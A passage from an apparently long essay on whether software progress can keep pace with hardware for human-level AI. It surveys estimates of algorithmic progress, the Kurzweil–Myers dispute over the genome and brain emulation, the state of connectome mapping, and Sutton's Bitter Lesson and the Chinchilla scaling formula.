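Processor speed doubled about 10 times in those fifteen years and the efficiency of the algorithms about 15 times, so algorithms account for some 60 percent of the improvement, counted in doublings. This is a fairer comparison than the ratio of the two gains, by which algorithms contributed 43 times as much as hardware. Software in this field was clearly improving in the years up to 2003, so a claim at the time that software in general was standing still would have been wrong here.

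### Twenty years at Kurzweil's own rates

Kurzweil's estimate that programmers' productivity doubles only every six years is much less favorable to him. As evidence, he wrote in his 2001 reply to Lanier that three or four people could do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. If four people could do in three months what had taken twelve people a year, each person had become 12 times as productive, which is a doubling about every seven years. His estimate is therefore plausible for his own teams, but he gave no data for the industry.

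At his rates, a programmer's output doubles every six years. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, then over twenty years it grows by a factor of 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, while a programmer's output grows by a factor of 2<sup>20/6</sup>, or about ten.

These rates support most of what Lanier said about hand-written software. If an intelligent program needed code in proportion to the machine it ran on, there would never be enough programmers to write it. Kurzweil needed software that could grow without a matching amount of programming, so he relied on self-organizing methods and on copying the brain.

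He wrote that hardware had improved steadily while gains in software were less predictable. He quoted two engineers who called these gains "worm-holes in development time" because a single discovery can match years of improvement in chips. He welcomed such discoveries but said his forecast did not depend on faster algorithms. So the figures that best support him against Lanier do little to support his date for human-level AI.

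### A known method and a missing one

Someone who holds the software objection can accept all of these figures, because doing a known task in fewer steps is different from finding a method for a task that nobody can program. Programmers in 1988 already knew how to solve Grötschel's planning model, although their program would have taken 82 years to reach the right answer. No program of 1988 would have learned to hold a sensible conversation, even if it had run for that long.

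The President's advisers recognized part of this problem. They wrote that programs for speech recognition, translation and chess had also improved remarkably, but that the gain was hard to quantify because it was "as much in the realm of quality as of execution time". They could put a clear number on progress in linear programming because every correct program gives an equally good answer. So the clearest measurements come from tasks that don't have the missing-method problem.

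The distinction is less sharp in practice. Nobody can do a task that takes 82 years, so a faster algorithm can make a new activity possible. This matters most for programs that learn. A developer who can reach last year's ability with a tenth of the training compute can use the rest to train a larger model, which may have abilities no earlier model had. Efficiency can help produce new abilities in this way only if somebody already has a learning method that keeps improving with more computation.

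Another weakness of Kurzweil's examples is that he chose them himself. He insisted that they were "not anomalies" and listed other areas of improvement, including sorting. But a method that John von Neumann described in 1945 sorts a million items with about 20 million comparisons. Mathematicians have proved that any method based on comparing pairs needs more than 18 million in the worst case, so there was little room for improvement. A person who picked sorting instead of Bentley's equation would conclude that algorithms had hardly improved since the 1940s.

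In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace examined a standard type of logic puzzle, chess and Go, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, planning problems such as linear programming, and machine learning. She found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, and that most of them came in small steps. This is good evidence that substantial progress isn't confined to one or two cases. It also suggests that Grötschel's planning model was an unusually favorable example. However, people had measured performance in all of her fields for years, so these fields may not represent tasks for which no working program exists.

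### How to measure progress in AI

Since about 2020, researchers have tried to measure algorithmic progress in AI. This is difficult because the standard tests, called benchmarks, go out of date. When an old model fails all of a new test, or a new model passes all of an old one, the score doesn't show how far apart the two models are.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues from the research organization Epoch AI and Google DeepMind combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. The scale lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 1.60 on it, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 2.65.

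They then separated software from training compute with the formula C = k log F + b. C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The number k measures how much capability rises with compute when nothing else changes, and b measures everything else, including better algorithms and better data. They made the estimate in three steps:

1. They found k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, Meta used the same methods and data to train models of several sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average was 0.168.
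2. They used this k to calculate b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year.
3. They asked how much extra compute would have produced the same rise. The answer is e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6.

The training compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold each year, but the plausible range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. A lower k means that extra compute helps less, so software must account for more of the observed improvement. Each family had only four models, and the researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed.

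Because b covers everything except compute, a high value doesn't prove that anyone invented a better algorithm. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data. This still counts as software progress in the software objection's broad sense of "software", but selecting text carefully is a different activity from discovering how thought works.

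### Catching up with a model that exists

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of scores on a combined index of ten benchmarks, he found the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. He then drew a line through those models to see how quickly the minimum compute fell.

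The median of his lines is a 16-fold reduction per year. An average weighted by how much he trusted each line gives 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. The lines vary enormously. The line for an index score of 50 shows a yearly reduction of about 2-fold, based on two models released five weeks apart, and he gave it no weight. The line for a score of 45 shows about 30,000-fold, based on six models released within seven months. Leaving out only that line lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold.

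Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, criticized the method in the comments. He first argued that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both and still got 44 and 16, and Shah withdrew the claim. Shah also pointed out that developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time. Either effect would make a later, smaller model look more capable than it is. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also need less training compute because they use more computation on each question. Even so, Shah agreed that 3 times a year was too low for this kind of progress. MIRI's summary gives Scher's forecast for the following year as 20 times, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to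 200.

Scher specified that he had measured how quickly developers catch up to an existing ability. This is much easier than reaching the ability first, because other developers already know it is possible and can train a small model on the large model's output. His figure helps predict how quickly an AI system will become cheap enough for others to copy, but the software objection is about the first system to have an ability, which must exist before catching up can begin.

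### Gains that need a large computer

The longest record of progress in language models comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and other researchers. They estimated that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same result.

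Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from a change of network design, gives a predicted total of 21.7 times, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design. Even with generous allowances for inventions the researchers did not test, the total gain on small computers stayed below 100 times, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

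Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation when they trained larger models. Before 2017, the usual design for language was the LSTM, a network that reads a text one piece at a time. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, which compares all the pieces of a passage with one another. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of training, from about 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the training runs of 2023 and estimated an advantage of 352 times. The fast Fourier transform's advantage also grows with the size of the job.

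Their full calculation for 2023 has three parts:

- Replacing LSTMs with Transformers gave 352 times.
- A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of its training data gave 3.7 times. This gain also depends on scale.
- All the improvements that work equally well at any scale gave 2.6 times.

Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360 times, and the two that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total, counted in doublings. The remaining gap of 6.5 times might come from better data, inventions nobody tested, or errors in the extrapolation. Those errors could be large because the biggest Transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2023, and the researchers warned that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs.

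If they are right, much of the apparently steady progress in software came from growing hardware. Developers adopted the Transformer once, but its measured advantage kept rising because they trained with more compute every year. For someone who trained models with only 10<sup>16</sup> operations throughout the period, algorithms might have improved by a factor of only about 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law provides in ten years. The smooth curve that other researchers found could therefore be the result of one large discovery and a long series of bigger computers.

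The measured rate also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of recent Transformers that use only part of the network for each piece of text, which makes them about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. As the models in the series grow, their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises 63 percent a year, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer of the same scale, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

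This ties software to hardware more closely than either Lanier or Moravec did. Bigger computers made good ideas more valuable and may also have been needed to recognize them, since an invention that looks unimpressive in a small test can turn out to be the best one at full scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past advances by a University of Chicago team, who concluded that the largest ones needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate, as Moravec would have expected. But 72 percent of the measured gain, again counted in doublings, came from a single design change, the Transformer. Faster chips alone did not produce that design, and nobody could have predicted its date from a trend line.

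### Why the estimates disagree

Some estimates of algorithmic progress in AI look reassuringly close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) sets three side by side that correspond to halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. But one is for training compute and another is for the price of running finished models, while the third is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. A wider selection disagrees by much more:

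| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains at any scale | Training language models, 2012–2023 | 1.1 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all gains | The same, at the scale of the leading models | 2.1 times |
| Ho, Besiroglu and others | Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability | 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
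| Scher | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

Part of the spread comes from uncertain data, but much of it comes from differences in what the estimates cover. The estimate of 1.1 times leaves out every gain that depends on scale. The estimate of 16 to 60 times includes gains from copying a stronger model and from training methods that developers apply after the main training run. Someone could cite a published estimate to argue either that software is barely improving or that it is improving very fast, so an estimate means little without a statement of what it covers.

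### Old tasks done cheaply and new tasks done at all

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli distinguished speed from ability in a mathematical model of AI research. Tadepalli defined "efficiency" as research output per unit of computing power on tasks AI can already do, and "capability" as the share of research tasks AI can do at all. In earlier models, enough copies of a weak researcher could always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli found this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

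He asked when AI could speed up its own development indefinitely without new hardware or more people, a modern version of Good's intelligence explosion. In his model, efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit progress, however fast it does the others, which is the software objection in mathematical form. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

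To measure capability, Tadepalli used METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete at a 50 percent success rate. That length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. He credited 46 percent of the growth to software and the rest to more training compute, which implies that software alone would double the length about every nine months. He also estimated, from the distribution of METR's task lengths, that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining work. His analysis is the closest thing to a measured rate for new abilities, though METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

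He then compared progress with the growth of research staff. For progress to sustain itself, each doubling of research effort must at least double both efficiency and capability, meaning the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research. His central estimates are 1.07 doublings for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. On these figures, AI is learning new tasks comfortably fast enough, but it is doubtful whether its efficiency at known tasks is improving fast enough. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the software objection.

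The estimates are very uncertain. Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, and he warned against reading this as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all his other inputs combined. Self-sustaining acceleration never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress, but it occurred in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. His model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If researchers need large machines to show that important ideas work, as the history of the Transformer suggests, a shortage of hardware could slow software progress even when AI does much of the research.

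## Can the human brain supply the missing software?

Kurzweil's main answer to the software objection was to take the methods of intelligence from the brain, a working example. He set out this plan in the chapter *Achieving the Software of Human Intelligence* of his 2005 book and called it reverse engineering, after the practice of taking a competitor's product apart to learn how it works.

Kurzweil explained the difficulty by imagining engineers who study an unfamiliar computer from the outside. With magnetic sensors around the case, they could see that one circuit board becomes active whenever the machine updates a database, which would tell them where the work happens but very little about how. With precise sensors on individual circuits, they could follow the signals and reconstruct the design. The brain scanners of 2005 were like the sensors around the case. The most common kind, functional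 MRI, tracks oxygen in the blood and showed details of one to three millimeters, far too coarse for single neurons. He expected much better instruments soon.

Kurzweil's best example of a finished model came from Lloyd Watts, who studied hearing. Watts turned findings about particular types of neurons and their connections into a program that located and identified sounds in real time. Kurzweil expected such models to be simpler than the tissue they imitated. Similarly, the physics of one transistor is complicated, but a few formulas can describe a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers.

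The plan works only if researchers understand each region well enough to describe what it does. Other advocates hoped to do without most of that understanding.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain's structure into a computer model detailed enough to reproduce its behavior. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a plan for this in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They argued that the builders would need a list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbors, but would not need to explain how these produce thought. For example, if the rhythms of brain activity turn out to matter for thinking, a correct model of the neurons will produce them whether or not anyone knows their purpose. They admitted that the builders would still need some understanding to decide which data to collect and to test the result.

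An emulation has to reproduce what happens inside the brain as well as the behavior it produces. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

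Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation would be infeasible without what they call scale separation, which means that at some level of detail, a model can summarize everything smaller without changing the result. Computers have such a level, so an engineer can copy one by reproducing its logic and ignoring the currents in its circuits. Turbulent water has no such level, because small swirls affect large ones. Nobody knows whether the brain has one or, if it does, where it lies.

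The builders would first have to scan the brain. Its thinnest fibers are about 50 nanometers wide. The workshop's participants mostly agreed that a scanner would need to distinguish blocks of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimeters contains about 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> such blocks. At one byte each, the images would fill more than a billion one-terabyte disks. Software would then have to trace every fiber from slice to slice, find the synapses and estimate each one's strength from its appearance.

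Running the model is a separate problem, and the computing power it takes depends on how much detail matters. Most participants expected the right level to be one of these:

| What the model includes | Storage (terabytes) | Speed (FLOP/s) | Earliest year that $1 million buys the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections between neurons and the timing of their signals | 8,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019 or 2042 |
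| The electrical state of each small part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033 or 2068 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in each part as well | 1,000,000 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044 or 2087 |

The earlier year in each row is based on the price of computing falling as fast as it had for supercomputers, and the later year on the slower trend for ordinary computers. The faster trend did not last. In 2025 a million dollars would have bought about 500 of Nvidia's RTX 5090 cards, with a combined peak of about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, a twentieth of what the table's first row requires for 2019.

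Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if a model of the brain's electrical activity is enough. They expected computing power and money for large scanning facilities to be the main limits. They also saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately.

### The genome as a limit on complexity

Some critics doubted that anyone could handle the brain's complexity by either method. Thomas Ray, a zoologist who also works on evolutionary algorithms, thought that a system equivalent to the brain would take billions of lines of code. Kurzweil answered that the brain's design must be much shorter, because a brain grows from the instructions in a fertilized egg. His calculation has three steps:

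1. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits. That makes six billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes.
2. Much of the genome is repetitive. Kurzweil estimated that compression would leave 30 to 100 million bytes, less than the program Microsoft Word.
3. Slightly more than half of this describes the brain. In 2010 he put the compressed genome at 50 million bytes and the brain's share at 25 million, which he converted into a million lines of code.

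He thought that the cell's machinery for reading DNA would not add enough to change the order of magnitude. The argument doesn't depend much on the compression, since even 800 million bytes is tiny next to the brain's 100 trillion connections. Kurzweil explained the difference by repetition. The cerebellum, for instance, repeats a pattern of four types of neuron billions of times, with random variations, and the genome has to specify the pattern only once.

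The biologist P. Z. Myers rejected the argument in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (August 2010), objecting that the genome contains instructions for making proteins and switching them on and off, not a design for a brain. The brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another. His example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that, by his reckoning, Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists could not have worked out what RHEB does from its sequence. They found out by altering one protein at a time and measuring the effect on others. Running the genome as a program would therefore require simulating the whole development of the embryo.

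Myers correctly predicted that in 2020 nobody would be able to give a computer an unknown protein sequence and get back a complete description of what the protein does. By the end of that year, DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins, another gap Myers had pointed out, but a protein's shape is only part of such a description.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to build a brain from the genome, and had used the genome only to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) objected to this use as well. He argued that if a process starts with a small amount of information and later events keep adding more, the initial amount does not limit the complexity of the result. For example, the number of transistors in an Intel processor does not measure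 the information in the operating systems and games that run on it, and a perfect copy of the processor would not come with the game *Halo: Reach* installed.

### What the limit does and does not establish

The dispute is about where the added information comes from. When a process follows fixed rules without outside influence, the rules and the starting point fully describe the result, however complicated it looks. Kurzweil's example was the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed picture that a computer draws by repeating one short formula. Any information in the brain beyond what the genome and the chemistry of cells provide must therefore come from chance or the surroundings.

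Chance probably matters least. Myers pointed out that every pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, is "as unique as a snowflake", and that the genome does not specify the differences. But these differences vary from person to person, and people can all think. Someone designing a mind would have to allow for such variation but would not need to copy any particular brain's. Kurzweil's claim about the general design of a newborn's brain is therefore well supported, provided that the environment in the womb contributes little to that design.

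Most of what makes an adult capable is missing from the 25 million bytes of the compressed genome, just as the game is missing from the processor. Kurzweil put the information in a mature brain at 10<sup>18</sup> bits, about a billion times what he allowed for the genome. Even his much lower estimate of what a person knows, 10<sup>13</sup> bits, is more than 10,000 times the size of the compressed genome. Kurzweil can answer that children acquire their knowledge from ordinary experience, and that a machine with the right learning methods might do the same.

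A short design can also be very hard to find. The number of possible 25-million-byte programs has about 60 million digits, so nobody could find the right one by trying them in turn. Someone who saw only the Mandelbrot picture would have trouble working out its formula. The brain's short design is in the human genome. Researchers had read nearly all of the genome by 2003, but they still cannot derive the brain's methods from it. Microsoft Word is a misleading comparison because its programmers knew what each part was supposed to do before they wrote it.

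The genome argument is therefore a good answer to Grobstein's suspicion that the program would be too long for anyone to write. It is a much weaker answer to McCarthy's view that the field lacks ideas, since a short idea can still take a century to find.

Like AI Impacts, Myers complained that Kurzweil had not measured progress in understanding the brain, so he might as well have said five years or fifty. Myers compared relying on exponential growth alone to expecting a million dollars in twenty years from a penny in the bank. Even if the penny doubled every year, it would be worth only about $10,500 by then. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), which took a position between the two, agreed that Kurzweil had not quantified how much of the brain researchers understood.

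### Chemistry that the wiring leaves out

Thomas Ray also argued that nobody can separate the brain's information processing from its biology, an objection that applies to emulation as well as to reverse engineering. Blood keeps the brain alive, for example, but it also carries hormones that affect how neurons behave. The neuroscientist Anthony Bell added that molecular processes inside each neuron alter how it responds to signals, and that nitric oxide and local electric fields spread between neurons without passing through their connections.

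Kurzweil thought all of this would be easy to model. He replied that a hormone carries little information because its level in the blood affects many synapses at once. Mathematics can describe such effects, and a computer can calculate them to any desired precision. That is a fair answer to the claim that a computer could never model these effects. But somebody first has to find out which chemicals matter, which cells they reach and what they do there.

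*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimeter long, may be the best illustration of how hard this is. It has 302 neurons by the usual count, although Zanichelli and colleagues give 300. In 1986, after 15 years of work, biologists published a nearly complete map of its wiring, with about 5,000 chemical synapses. They traced the neurons with colored pens on printed microscope images because their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was not powerful enough. An ordinary computer today has more than enough power to simulate the worm, so hardware is no longer the obstacle.

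In 2023 a team used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time while recording the others, and measured how signals traveled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on its wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The worm makes more than 300 small signaling molecules called neuropeptides. Some of them act within seconds, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation of the worm includes them. Ray was right that the chemistry matters. Kurzweil may still be right that a computer can model it, but in twenty years nobody has done so even for the worm's 302 neurons.

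Existing simulations reproduce small parts of the worm's behavior:

- OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a virtual worm that can crawl. Signals pass from its simulated neurons to its body but not back again.
- BAAIWorm, from 2024, connects 136 simulated neurons to a virtual body and surroundings, with signals going both ways. It moves in a realistic zigzag toward a chemical. Its designers tested their models of single neurons against direct measurements for only five neurons, and adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings.
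- Simeon and other researchers trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. The researchers estimated that they would need recordings from about 8,400 worms to predict roughly two minutes.

The worm's wiring offers some support for Kurzweil. As many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, yet both can still crawl and find food. Many details evidently don't matter much, but biologists don't yet know which ones a model can leave out.

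### The forecast for 2025

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that "within twenty years we will have detailed models and simulations" of the brain's several hundred regions, up from the couple of dozen that existed then. The twenty years ended in 2025, and Zanichelli and colleagues published their survey of the field that autumn:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in detail | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
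| Worm | 302 | About ten worms | A partial brain that steers a virtual body |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with corrections under way | Particular circuits, such as one for eye movement |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | A whole female brain and a male's brain and nerve cord | Whole-brain models of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | Tens of millions | One cubic millimeter, 0.2 percent of the brain | Parts of the cortex, with many connections inferred |
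| Human | About 100 billion | About one cubic millimeter, 0.00007 percent of the brain | Very large networks with simplified neurons |

The cubic millimeter of mouse brain whose map was published in 2025 comes from the part of the cortex that processes vision. Software identified about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in it, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, researchers identified about 16,000 cells and fully checked 104.

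Kurzweil's forecast was wrong by a wide margin. His standard was easier to meet than emulation, since he wanted models that do a brain region's job rather than copies of every neuron in it, but no collection of several hundred such models exists. AI systems now recognize speech and images very well, as certain brain regions do, but their developers trained them on recordings and photographs instead of working out how those regions operate. In his 2010 reply to Myers, Kurzweil said that researchers would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, which gives him until 2030.

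The tools improved more slowly than Kurzweil expected. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of brain activity researchers can record at one time, accounting for both the number of neurons and the speed of measurement, grew about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025, or one doubling every two and a half years. Kurzweil saw the data doubling every year, which would have produced a 130,000-fold increase over the same period. His figures covered scanning more broadly, so the comparison is approximate, but differences in definition can't explain so large a gap.

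The cost of mapping has also fallen, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron in the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $10 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle to simulating a mouse brain than a human one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified simulation of every neuron in a mouse brain needs about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, which one modern AI chip can provide, and one to two terabytes of memory, which would take several chips. Nobody has that simulation because the wiring of the other 99.8 percent of the brain is unmapped and there are too few measurements of how its neurons behave. This is a clear example of the software objection, because the missing part is the information to run on the hardware.

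### Brain-sized simulations without a brain's wiring

Researchers had shown much earlier that they could run a network as large as a brain without learning much from it. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2005 simulation by Eugene Izhikevich with 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, about as many as a person has. It ran on 27 processors and took 50 days to calculate one second of activity. The network's connections did not come from any person's brain. To save memory, the program generated them again each time it needed them instead of storing them.

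A reader who commented on Myers's second post cited Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who had said that a computer could simulate the whole human brain within ten years. Markram had already led a project to model a tiny column of cortex with about 10,000 neurons. In 2013 the European Union began funding his Human Brain Project, the most expensive attempt to simulate a human brain. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter the next year criticizing its aims and management, and the project moved away from simulating a whole brain toward building shared research tools. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced detailed atlases of the brain and a computing service for neuroscientists, but no working simulation of a human brain.

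One failed project can't show that the goal is impossible, and poor management may have contributed to the outcome. But the failure does show that a large budget and fast computers were not enough, as someone who held the software objection would have predicted.

### Allen and Greaves's prediction

Allen and Greaves predicted in 2011 that progress on this route would be slow, and so far it has been. The worm also confirms their point that a scan does not reveal how the scanned parts behave, since biologists have had its wiring diagram for four decades and still can't simulate the whole animal. The discovery that so many of its signals bypass the wiring is the kind of added difficulty they meant by the complexity brake.

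The fruit fly's wiring diagram has proved more useful than their comparison with a bird's anatomy suggests. That comparison implied that a diagram of connections would reveal very little about how the brain works. But models built from the fly's wiring, with fairly simple rules for the neurons, have predicted how its feeding and grooming circuits respond. These models leave out most of the fly's chemistry and don't amount to an emulation.

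The slow pace also has possible explanations other than complexity. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. A larger effort could scan tissue faster, because laboratories can take as long as they like over preserved tissue and run many microscopes in parallel. Money would help less with recording activity in a living mammal's brain, where Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to remain severe for the foreseeable future. They propose to learn how structure determines function in small animals, then use that knowledge to infer what cannot be recorded in larger ones. Allen and Greaves have been right about the pace so far, but the record is not enough to tell whether this approach will work by 2045, so their claim about the date remains unsettled.

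### How much of today's AI came from neuroscience

Neuroscience did contribute the basic idea behind modern AI. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Frank Rosenblatt built on this in the 1950s with the perceptron, a simple network that could learn by adjusting the strength of its connections. Research on the visual system of cats later influenced the design of networks that recognize images. This work drew on a rough understanding of neurons, long before the detailed scans that Kurzweil was counting on.

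The later steps owed much less to biology. Neural networks revived in the 1980s with backpropagation, a method that works backward from an error to calculate how much to change each connection. Kurzweil himself wrote that it was not a feasible model of how real brains learn, because mammals do not appear to have the backward connections it would need. The Transformer, which produced most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, came from engineers working on machine translation.

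Kurzweil expected the study of the brain to provide the methods for AI, but since 2005 much of the help has gone from AI to brain research. Engineers developed neural networks without a theory of the brain, and these networks now trace neurons through millions of microscope images. Without them, the maps of the fruit fly's neurons would have taken far longer to finish.

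## Can computing power produce the software through learning?

To make the programs that now trace neurons for brain researchers, engineers wrote a training program rather than rules for recognizing a neuron. A computer then used the training program to calculate a network's parameters from examples. Critics from Lanier to Allen and Greaves mostly thought of software as something people have to design. If a computer can produce most of a program by calculation, faster hardware helps to create software as well as to run it.

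### One step of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most of its training consists of predicting the next one. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". A single step goes roughly like this:

1. The computer turns the tokens up to "is" into numbers, and the network combines these with its parameters by multiplying and adding. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Early in training, "Paris" might get 5 percent.
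2. The training program calculates the error, or loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. For 5 percent the loss is 3.0. For 50 percent it would be 0.7, and for 100 percent it would be zero.
3. The program works backward from the loss to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect it. Raising one particular parameter by 0.01 might raise the loss by 0.002.
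4. The program moves every parameter a tiny distance in the direction that lowers the loss, so it reduces this one slightly. "Paris" might now get 5.1 percent.

In practice, each training step averages the loss over a large batch of unrelated texts, which favors parameter changes that improve predictions on many of them. A network predicts better when its parameters reflect facts about France or rules of grammar, even though nobody enters these by hand.

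The core of such a training program fits in a few hundred lines, although developers add much more code to coordinate thousands of chips. The model it produces is far larger. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, has 70 billion parameters. Typing them in at one per second would take a person more than 2,000 years, even if the person knew what values to type. Grobstein had suspected that a program for a mind could exist only if it emerged without detailed design, and training is one way that can happen. Developers can't explain how the parameters produce most of a model's answers, so they obtained the model's abilities without the deep understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary.

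People still choose the training data, the network's design, the measure of error and the rule for changing the parameters. The software objection now depends on how hard those choices are.

### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that AI researchers had repeatedly made the mistake of building their own knowledge of a problem into their software. He thought they did this because it helps within the few years of a typical project. Over a longer period, however, computing becomes much cheaper, and general methods that can use the extra computation overtake the hand-built knowledge. He named two such methods, search and learning.

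He gives four cases:

- In chess, most researchers were trying to capture how people understand the game. The program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on very deep search.
- In Go, researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge. Programs succeeded about twenty years after chess, when they combined search with learning from games against themselves.
- In speech recognition, programs of the 1970s that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Neural networks later went further in the same direction.
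- In vision, researchers first looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Modern networks learn their own features and recognize images much better.

McCarthy had drawn the opposite conclusion from chess and expected progress to come from understanding the problem. Sutton considered that understanding a distraction. He thought the contents of minds were endlessly complex, so researchers should build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". The record in Go supports Sutton's view, since programs reached the top level of play through search and learning.

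Sutton's essay is a stronger reply to the claim that people must write down what an intelligent program knows than to the claim that somebody must find the right method. He says that the older approach lost when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Even his vision example depends on a human idea, convolution, which makes a network apply the same small pattern detector across the whole image. He also chose his cases after the winners were known. The essay omits general methods that used a lot of computation and failed, such as the attempts to evolve software that disappointed Lanier.

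### A formula for prediction error

Sutton described a tendency over decades. Researchers then found that, for language models, they could predict quite accurately how much a given increase in computation would reduce the loss. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate their work. They fitted the results to a formula, which *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) writes as:

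L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

- L is the loss, the average prediction error per token.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens in its training text.
- E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict every word that a person will write.
- A and α (alpha) describe the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets the amount, and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
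- B and β (beta) do the same for the limited amount of text.

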